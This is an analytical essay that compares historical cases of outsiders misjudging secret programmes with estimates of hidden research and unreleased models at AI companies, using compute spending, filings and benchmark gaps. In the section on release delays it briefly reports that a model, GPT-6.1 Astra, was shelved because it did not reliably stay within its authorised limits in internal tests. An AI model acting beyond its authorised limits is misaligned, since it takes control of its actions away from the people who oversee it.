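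By late 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Allied Alsos mission investigating German nuclear research, seemed convinced that Germany had no nuclear weapons programme, according to the Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025). Yet in mid-March 1945 another member of the mission, the astronomer Gerard Kuiper, wrote in a letter that the Allies could still lose the war "if certain high explosives are developed in time". The Rider Institute reads this as fear of a nuclear weapon and asks what Kuiper had found out. The letter is weak evidence of a German programme, but it does suggest that two members of the mission could still disagree weeks before the war in Europe ended, even with captured laboratories and papers to study.

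The American belief in a "missile gap" is easier to assess, because we have both the forecasts and the true numbers. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it began launching satellites. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that it had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA papers that year accepted the claim as fact, according to Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history. In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies approved a forecast of how many ICBM launchers the Soviets would have:

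| Date | Actual number | Main forecast | US Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main forecast of Soviet ICBM numbers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had good evidence that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed that they would deploy it widely. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few. The SS-6 was a good rocket but an awkward weapon, because its very cold fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long.

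Some of the analysts noticed that the evidence didn't fit a large missile force. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 possible launch sites and confirmed only the test range. U-2 spy planes hadn't photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so they could have missed launch sites there. But Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Parkinson and Potter say that the absence of any sign of such an effort "could not be explained away". The Air Force instead concluded from the same lack of evidence that American intelligence was failing to find the missiles.

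Inlow's argument was good, but it barely changed the official numbers. That August, the head of the CIA still preferred a figure of 400 for mid-1963. Better evidence settled the matter in 1961. New satellites photographed far more of the Soviet Union than the planes had, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. In September the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still at least twice the real number.

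Even then, the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. In the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), he puts the likely number at about 50, partly because he thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial missile force. The Air Force had an interest in a large threat, which would justify more American bombers and missiles. The CIA also had a reputation to protect, and its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that the official estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it, which seems generous given the numbers.

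British intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion went wrong in a similar way. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes assessments for British ministers, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no trace of the stockpiles (Northern Nevada Business Weekly, *Inquiry says British Iraq intelligence "seriously flawed"*, 2004). The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Committee of Privy Counsellors, 2004), an official inquiry led by Lord Butler, compared the assessments with the raw reports behind them.

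UN inspectors supplied most of the information about Iraq's weapons programmes until they left the country in December 1998. After that, Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, relied on five main human sources, two of whom dominated its reporting. The sources generally had no first-hand knowledge of the programmes. When MI6 checked them after the war, it withdrew one source's reports and came to doubt much of what two others had said. It still trusted the remaining two, whose reports had been the least alarming.

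The inquiry found no deliberate distortion, but it did find that past underestimates of Iraq affected later judgements for longer than past overestimates did. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and in 1995 it admitted to a biological programme that it had long denied. Analysts sensibly made worst-case estimates to protect soldiers, but later assessments sometimes repeated the numbers without the warning that they were worst cases. When Iraq declared less than those numbers, it looked as though it was lying.

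In 1990, a single new informant, whose reliability nobody had established, reported that Iraq had turned plague into a weapon. Little new evidence followed, and most of it was historical or unconvincing. Yet plague stayed in British assessments of Iraq's weapons until March 2003, partly because nothing had ruled out the original report. The Committee of Privy Counsellors also examined Iraq's attempts to buy at least 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, which could have been used in machines for enriching uranium after substantial re-engineering. Analysts were right that Iraq wanted the tubes, but there was overwhelming evidence that it wanted them for ordinary rockets.

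According to the inquiry, programmes are easier to hide when they use equipment that also has civilian uses. Such equipment helped the Soviet Union hide a biological weapons programme and made it hard for Iraq to convince anyone that it no longer had one.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | People and period | What outsiders could see | What they concluded | Were they right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
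| Public-key cryptography | Three people at GCHQ, 1969–74; public in 1997 | Nothing specific | Diffie, Hellman and the RSA team were first | No |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About ten at IBM, plus the NSA, from 1974; IBM's account in 1994 | The full cipher, without the reasons for its design | Perhaps a hidden weakness | Right about a secret, wrong about its content |
| American atomic bomb | More than 100,000 people, 1942–45 | Papers on fission had stopped | Flerov inferred a secret bomb project | Yes |
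| Soviet biological weapons | Thousands of people, from the early 1970s; defector in 1989 | Civilian institutes and an anthrax outbreak | Some suspicion, but no idea of the scale | Mostly no |
| German atomic bomb | A limited research effort, 1939–45 | Leading physicists and the discovery of fission | Germany might build a bomb first | No; research existed, but no bomb |
| Missile gap | A real missile programme, but four launchers in mid-1961 | Tests, satellites and boasts | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | No |
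| Iraqi weapons | A past programme, but no stockpiles found after the 2003 invasion | Past use, concealment and a few informants | Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons | No |

### Secrets missing from the table

Only one of the seven judgements was simply right, but we can't use these cases to estimate how often outsiders are right, because they are famous for having surprising outcomes. If an analyst correctly concluded that little was going on in a rival's laboratory, the case probably got little attention.

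The table also leaves out secrets that nobody ever discovered. Someone making the same table in 1985 could have included the American and German bombs and the missile gap, but not GCHQ or IBM, and they wouldn't have known the scale of the Soviet biological programme. Although those last three secrets already existed, the table would have had no example of outsiders missing a large lead or programme, and its maker might have concluded that this hardly ever happens.

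The three secrets took between about 15 and 27 years to become public, so a list made today probably leaves out many recent ones. Suppose every secret had a 4% chance of becoming public each year. About a third would be public after ten years (1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 0.34), and about 70% after 30 years. Most secrets from the past decade would still be missing from the list, and the ones we knew about would tend to be those that leaked quickly.

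False alarms can also be missing from the historical record. Satellite photographs of the Soviet Union showed that the missile gap was false, and searches by inspectors after the invasion of Iraq showed that the country had no stockpiles. Where nobody gets that kind of access, a mistaken belief in a secret programme can fade without anyone establishing that it was wrong. The cases can therefore show how outsiders go wrong, but not how often, or whether they miss real programmes more often than they believe in ones that don't exist.

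### How far the cases apply to AI

IBM's work on DES is the closest match for the unpublished research of a known AI company. Outsiders could study DES, and they knew that IBM had made it and was withholding the reasons for its design. A released AI model could likewise get its abilities from methods that outsiders will recognise only after discovering them independently.

A lead of 15 years on a single idea seems much less likely in AI, though. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas several large companies are now looking for much the same improvements in AI. IBM's designers also stayed silent for national security reasons, while AI researchers can take what they know to a competitor. GCHQ's lead of two to six years may be a better comparison, but far fewer people worked in cryptography then than work in AI now.

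Turning an idea into something useful also takes more equipment in AI than in cryptography. Ellis and Cocks needed very little to develop theirs. An AI researcher can have an idea alone, but usually has to train models to find out whether it works, and a frontier model needs a great many chips and a lot of electricity. A small unknown group could therefore hide an idea as well as GCHQ did, but would struggle to hide the chips and electricity needed to build a frontier model with it. In that respect AI is more like the atomic bomb. If someone found a way to train a frontier model with far less compute, a covert project could be nearly as small as GCHQ's.

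Flerov's method would work badly on today's AI companies because they have commercial reasons to stop publishing. It might work better on academics. If a dozen university researchers in the same speciality stopped publishing within a few months and none had announced a new job, a state project would be one plausible explanation.

Biopreparat is probably the most worrying precedent for a covert state project. A data centre that serves ordinary customers can also train a secret model, much as a vaccine laboratory could work on weapons, so finding the building doesn't reveal its purpose. But the Soviet state could stop its scientists from travelling or talking to journalists. A private company can't control its staff to that extent, so the case doesn't show that thousands of employees at an AI company would keep quiet for 15 years.

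The missile gap and Iraq show the risk of assuming that a developer has built whatever it could have built. An analyst who sees a company buy 100,000 chips might assume that they are all training a secret model, when the company may be using most of them to run models for customers. A company may also exaggerate the abilities of its unreleased models to impress investors or rivals, as Khrushchev exaggerated his missile forces. If it refuses to let outsiders examine a model, it may be hiding either a breakthrough or a disappointing result.

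Such a mistake might also be harder to correct in AI. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a photograph of a data centre can't show what the models inside can do. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years before better evidence ended it, and a false belief that a rival secretly has AGI could last longer.

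## How much research do the known AI companies keep to themselves?

AI companies don't publish a count of the experiments they run, so the best available measure is their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on research compute with what they spent on the final training runs of their released models. Denain and Wu published the comparison through Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry.

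| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs | Other spending per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The last column shows other spending per dollar spent on final training runs. It equals (1 − f)/f, where f is the share spent on final training runs, from the column before it. For OpenAI, this is 0.904/0.096, or about 9.4. The other spending went to experiments at various sizes, basic research, synthetic data (training material that a model generates) and models that the companies never released.

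These companies spend far more on computing for research than on staff. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on its staff, according to Epoch AI. At Z.ai, the ratio was about two and a half to one in the first half of that year. So an outsider who estimates hidden research from the number of researchers leaves out the larger expense.

### How the estimate works

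MiniMax and Z.ai went public on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which required them to publish detailed accounts. Their totals come from those accounts.

OpenAI's total comes from press reports about documents that it showed investors in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the documents put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users). They also listed $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading that cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion and the total for training and research $5 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would drop to 8%. The documents also relied on forecasts for the last quarter of 2024.

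Epoch AI then had to estimate what the final runs cost. For most models it started from the number of operations:

cost = FLOP / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the rated number of operations a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. The figure 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia H800 chips, which are rated at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. They also assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training and a chip price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

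At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. It would cost $12 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $56 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price. Because the answer varies so much, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values and reported the median with a range around it. Each time, they applied the same utilisation and price to every model. This was sensible because if chips were cheaper than assumed, they were probably cheaper for all the models, so the errors wouldn't cancel out.

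Epoch AI used a different method for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, because it had better evidence about the chips than about the number of operations. That evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low figures give a cost of about $130 million at $1.50 per chip per hour, and the high figures give about $1.2 billion at $3. Even the higher cost would be only 24% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere is much more certain than the exact figure of 9.6%.

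MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of its estimated final training, and Denain and Wu could say only that it probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to OpenAI's. That figure is too low, because the research total still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing Hailuo. Still, the apparent difference between the two companies may come largely from one poorly documented model.

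These figures have smaller problems too. Denain and Wu give the utilisation for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of later training, as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The lower range would make that stage two to five times as expensive. MiniMax's $141 million for a full year is less than the $142 million that Epoch AI gives elsewhere for only the last nine months of that year, so one figure must be wrong. Z.ai's total covers only computing services bought from other companies. Including the hardware Z.ai owns would push the share of final runs below 12.3%.

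### Why 90% of the spending is not 90% of the secrets

The 9.6% estimate separates spending on released models from all other spending, so it doesn't measure how much of its research OpenAI discloses. OpenAI can release a model and keep its methods secret. For example, it hadn't said how many chips it used for GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI had to look for them in satellite images. And some of the spending on everything else led to published papers.

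Some of it also contributed indirectly to the released models. Companies generate synthetic data to train models on, and they use small experiments to make design choices for the final training run. Outsiders can use the resulting model even though they never see the experiments.

The other spending also includes both unpublished research and unreleased models. If a company trains a large model and then shelves it, the cost is counted in the same category as small tests. Denain and Wu left out models that the companies sold to particular customers without a public release. They doubt this matters much, because such models probably needed only a little extra training on top of released ones.

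A dollar also buys less calculation in experiments than in final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next test. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's $9.40 would pay for only 4.7 times as many operations as the dollar it spent on final training. A count of operations still wouldn't measure what anyone learned from them.

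The comparison also covers only three companies, of which only OpenAI was at the frontier. OpenAI's figure is for 2024, before developers had greatly expanded their use of compute. Still, the comparison shows that the known companies have plenty of room for hidden research. It would be a mistake to assume from the cost of GPT-4.5 that the model accounted for most of what OpenAI was doing.

### How much compute the developers have now

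Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) contains estimates of all the compute that five American and British-based developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
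| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI estimated these ranges from any electrical power capacity that developers disclose, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips and use many of them for other things, such as renting computing to customers. Counting all of Google's chips would therefore badly overestimate what DeepMind has.

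OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its power capacity over several years. That capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew more, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

OpenAI's research compute seems to have roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, even as customers took a larger share of the total. In 2024 research and training took up about three quarters of its compute spending ($5 billion out of $6.8 billion), and three quarters of that year's capacity was about 285,000 H100-equivalents. In 2025 they took up about half of its compute, and half of its year-end capacity would be roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents.

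If a tenth of the compute still went on final runs, nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents were used for other work. Nobody has shown that the 2024 proportion still holds, and it could have risen or fallen, but the amount of compute matters even if the proportion has changed a lot. According to Epoch AI, one million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A company with that capacity could train a model that would once have been its flagship, learn from it and discard it, and outsiders would have no particular reason to notice.

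### What Anthropic has told investors

Stock-market filings are better evidence than press leaks, because a company that misleads investors in a filing can face legal action. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The filing is preliminary, and Anthropic warns on its cover that the information is incomplete and may change.

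Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as in the first half of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and giving people free access to Claude cost at most an estimated $640 million. Subtracting both leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. By the same method, the share was about 51% in the first half of 2025.

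Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, citing the Financial Times, reports a simpler version of this figure, in which only about 25% of Anthropic's computing capacity serves paying customers and the rest goes to research and training. This probably overstates the research share, because it counts free use of Claude as research and training.

Even the 66% combines unpublished research with internal deployment. When an Anthropic employee asks Claude to write code, the computing cost counts as research and development, so the figure would rise if staff used Claude more, even if they ran no extra experiments. This internal use could become a large part of the total. The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, says that Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and that the company claims it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

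Anthropic told investors that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It didn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers. It named the types of chip it uses, but not the percentage of each or the amount of electrical power. Repeating Denain and Wu's calculation for Anthropic would also require an estimate of the compute behind each released Claude model and a way to subtract the company's own use of Claude from the total.

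Some important financial figures are blank in Anthropic's filing, including its total future commitments and its third-quarter revenue. thezvi seems right to disagree with people who thought Anthropic was hiding the third-quarter results, since the company filed only 26 days after the quarter ended and can add them in an amendment.

The filing makes it possible to check earlier estimates based on press reports. Using reports from the technology news site The Information, Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or $6.8 billion together. Anthropic's own figure for compute and infrastructure was $7.33 billion, according to The Indian Express, which drew on Reuters' review of an earlier draft, so the estimate was about 7% too low. Epoch AI's estimate of total costs was further off, at $9.7 billion against operating expenses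 of $12.65 billion, probably in part because it started from a measure of losses that leaves out some expenses. The close match on compute makes OpenAI's $5 billion figure, which also came from press reports, slightly more credible, but it doesn't prove that the next leak will be as accurate.

These totals go out of date quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

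OpenAI has made no comparable filing public. It submitted one confidentially, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that it has pushed its listing to 2027. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 came out through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion that year and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The payments don't show how OpenAI used the chips, but Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025, with perhaps $8 billion of that for research and training.

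Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues that the public can't see what is happening inside AI laboratories and needs better information, and it proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators check such numbers from inside the company. As a start, it disclosed that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development during one week in July 2026 went to safety.

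That is more than other companies have offered, but one week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose the categories. The compute share also describes what the research was about and doesn't show whether any of it will be published. In the draft that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic didn't disclose how much money it had spent on safety research, even though safety is central to how it presents itself.

### Google DeepMind's stricter rules on papers

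Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a company that used to publish a great deal and then tightened its rules. It reportedly placed a six-month embargo on papers it considered "strategic" about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Scientists who spoke to the Financial Times said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web.

Google had a good commercial reason to publish less freely. It had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but was late to use it, as Sherwood News points out. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the same design. A manager at Google could easily conclude from that experience that the company should keep the next such idea to itself for a while.

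But protecting methods doesn't explain everything DeepMind reportedly held back. Researchers said the company withheld unflattering results about Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither would help a competitor build a better system the way a new training method would. If the reports are accurate, the literature is missing some information about how well existing models work, which customers and safety researchers would want. Scientists frustrated by the new rules may have been more willing to talk to a journalist, so their accounts probably don't give a balanced picture of how often this happens.

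Anita Schjøll Abildgaard runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company building an AI tool for science. She told The Next Web that the change "marks the end of an era of openness and collaboration". She gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. More than two million researchers have used its second version, and two of its creators won a Nobel Prize for it. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something so important as readily under the new rules.

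AlphaFold may not be the best example. The reported embargo covers generative AI, where Google competes directly with OpenAI, and a tool for biologists reveals much less that a chatbot company could use. Her own company also benefits when larger ones publish their work for free. DeepMind could keep publishing a lot of science while withholding what it learns about training language models, and its total number of papers might hardly change. Any count of publications has this weakness, including Ioannidis's, because it treats a routine paper and a major training method alike.

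### What companies withhold about models they have released

Epoch AI had difficulty estimating how much compute OpenAI used to train its models, which is another indication of what the company keeps to itself. The high estimate for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, was five times the low one. Estimates for the video model Sora Turbo ranged from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 100.

OpenAI also trained "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on top of earlier models. Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the original model. Customers were already paying to use these models and could test what they did, but could not learn even roughly how much compute the extra training had taken.

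The Chinese companies reveal more, partly because MiniMax and Z.ai publish most of their models. But Denain and Wu still had to guess the training compute of several models because the developers hadn't given enough detail. Their guess for Hailuo 02, one of MiniMax's most important commercial products, was among the least certain.

### How much an advantage the hidden methods give

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. If companies hid most of what they learn, rivals that rely on published work should be further behind than that. Developers of open models also generally have less compute than the American leaders, which must explain some of the lag, so secret methods alone may account for less than four months.

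Denain and Wu mention that a company can catch up without seeing a rival's research by reading published papers, hearing rumours, studying how a model behaves, or simply finding out that something is possible. Knowing that a kind of training works can save a lot of money, because the company can stop spending on the alternatives, even if it still has to work out the details.

A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with more than 13 million Claude exchanges. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could be a sign of distillation. But GLM-5 might have learned the name from the large amount of Claude-written text now on the internet, and Denain and Wu give the finding little weight.

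If followers can skip much of the experimenting, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax seems to, at 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's share, at 12.3%, is much closer to OpenAI's. Given this mixed result and the uncertainty about Hailuo, the spending data can't show how much followers save. A company that knew exactly what to do could have reproduced OpenAI's 2024 models for about $480 million, the cost of the final runs, instead of $5 billion. No real follower knows that much, so the true saving would be smaller.

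Distillation also makes the four-month lag harder to interpret. A company that trains its model on a competitor's answers can get some of the benefit of a secret training method without discovering the method. Its model may score well on popular tests while the company remains much less able than the competitor to build the next model by itself. So a short lag shows that hidden methods don't protect a released model's lead for long, but not that followers have made the same discoveries.

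It also depends on the leaders continuing to release their best models. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, because each release brings in customers and revenue. If a developer kept its best model to itself, rivals couldn't train on its answers, and the gap could grow well beyond four months without comparisons of released models showing it.

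## How far ahead of the public models are the unreleased ones?

In March 2026 Anthropic had a model well ahead of anything it sold, and the public found out by accident. The software behind the company's website made uploaded files public by default, which exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). According to drafts of a blog post among them, Anthropic had finished training a model called Claude Mythos, which scored dramatically higher than the company's best released model, Claude Opus 4.6, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic then confirmed that it was already testing the model with selected customers.

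On 7 April, Anthropic officially announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a limited group of organisations. Everyone else got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

### How long the public waits

The table covers models that outsiders knew about in 2026 before they could use them. Each count starts with the first public evidence of a model, because only the developer knows when it first worked.

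| Model | First public evidence | Announcement | Limited access | General release | Days from first evidence to general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | By 27 March, from the leak | 7 April | Some customers by 27 March, more organisations from 7 April | 9 June, as Claude Fable 5 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August, from mathematical results | Named on 1 August; cyber warning on 7 August | From 3 September | In the days after 3 September | 33 to first access |
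| Research version of Claude | August, from a paper on prime numbers | August, without a product name | None known | None by 24 November | At least 85, if the same version produced the Riemann proof |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | By 8 September, from the Navier–Stokes result | Results only | None known | None by 24 November | At least 77 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September, from a press report | None | None known | Planned for October, then shelved | No release |
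| Gemini 4 Argon | By 30 September | 30 September | From 30 September | 13 October | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | Late October | Cyber defenders, late October | 10 November | About 10–20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 November, from press and user reports | 17 November | Possibly a small test by 5 November | 17 November | 12 |

OpenAI first named Astra in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which credits an internal version of the model with the results. Six days later, the company warned that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale of cyber capabilities. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI下一代模型或周五亮相，Astra、Sol等传闻细节仍有限* (2026), the first signs of GPT-6.2 Astra were a report in The Information that a new Astra was coming and posts by people who seemed to have test access to it. The October and November release dates come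 from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which took them from the developers' own pages.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in the table that its developer is known to have withdrawn. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's list of releases includes GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, but no GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the Journal's report. OpenAI may have repaired the shelved model and renumbered it, or trained a different one.

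The five models in the table that reached the public were released at most 74 days after the first outside sign of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Futures Project's essay on secret AGI, guesses that a capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because his period starts when the capability first exists and ends at the announcement. With Mythos, the leak came 11 days before the announcement, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how long the model had existed by then. Kokotajlo's guess may also describe the models of 2024, since the AI Futures Project published the essay in April 2025 after it had spent about a year in drafts.

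For some models, the knowledge cutoff limits how large the gap can be. This is the date at which a model's training data end, so the finished model can't be older. GPT-6.2 Astra has a cutoff of 18 May 2026, 183 days before OpenAI announced and released it, so that version existed unannounced for at most six months. The actual time was probably much shorter, because training and testing took some of those months. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, has a cutoff in June, between 132 and 161 days earlier. These figures don't rule out an older internal model with the same abilities.

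OpenAI's mathematics model suggests an even shorter gap. In September the company said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If OpenAI announced this soon afterwards, the capability was only weeks old when announced, but the public still couldn't use the model in late November. Developers may now be announcing some capabilities faster than Kokotajlo guessed, while taking longer to give people access to them. But we can't be sure, because the table would not include a model that has existed since the spring without anyone mentioning it.

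### From days to capability

A gap in time is how long outsiders wait for a model. A gap in capability is how much better the best internal model is than the best public one on a given day. The speed of progress connects them:

lead in time ≈ lead in capability / rate of progress

Suppose an internal model scores 12 points higher on some test than any public model. Public models will catch up in six months if they gain 2 points a month, or in two months if they gain 6. So a company that always releases its models after three months will have a bigger lead in capability when progress is fast, even though the public's wait is the same.

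Mythos Preview is a good case for measuring the second kind of gap, because Anthropic published its scores while withholding the model. R&D World (2026) set them beside those of three released models, Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Best of the three released models | Lead over the best, in points |
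|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 (GPT-5.4) | 20.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (hard academic questions) | 56.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 (GPT-5.4) | 6.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 (GPT-5.4) | 4.6 |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics) | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 (GPT-5.4) | 2.4 |
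| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.2 |

In olympiad mathematics, Mythos was 55 points ahead of Anthropic's released model but only 2.4 points ahead of OpenAI's. A large advance for one company can therefore add almost nothing to what the public already has. Mythos had a real lead in software engineering, where it failed about half as many SWE-bench Pro tasks as GPT-5.4 (22.2% versus 42.3%). On the science questions, the best models all scored so close to full marks that the test could hardly have shown a lead.

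The scores come from Anthropic's own system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with the ordinary tools that look for security flaws, or reported how often the model raised false alarms. Without that information, it's hard to know how useful its cyber results were to defenders.

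A preview can also differ from the model the public gets. The ARC Prize Foundation found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview it had tested earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. Anthropic deliberately keeps part of the gap after releasing its newest models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. People who rely on downloadable models wait longest, since these were already about four months behind the best released closed models in May.

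### Mathematics from models nobody else can use

Since 2025, outsiders have learned most about unreleased models from their results in mathematics. In July 2025, OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three former medallists graded its proofs. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. The ten results credited to Astra followed in August.

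In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Scientific American (2026) quoted the mathematician Luis Silvestre on the "crazy days" that followed. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results.

None of this directly measures how far ahead of the public models the unreleased ones were. When the August results appeared, the blogger Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much better Astra was than the released Fable and Sol models. The public could soon try it, since Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) credited those results to the Astra that OpenAI released in September.

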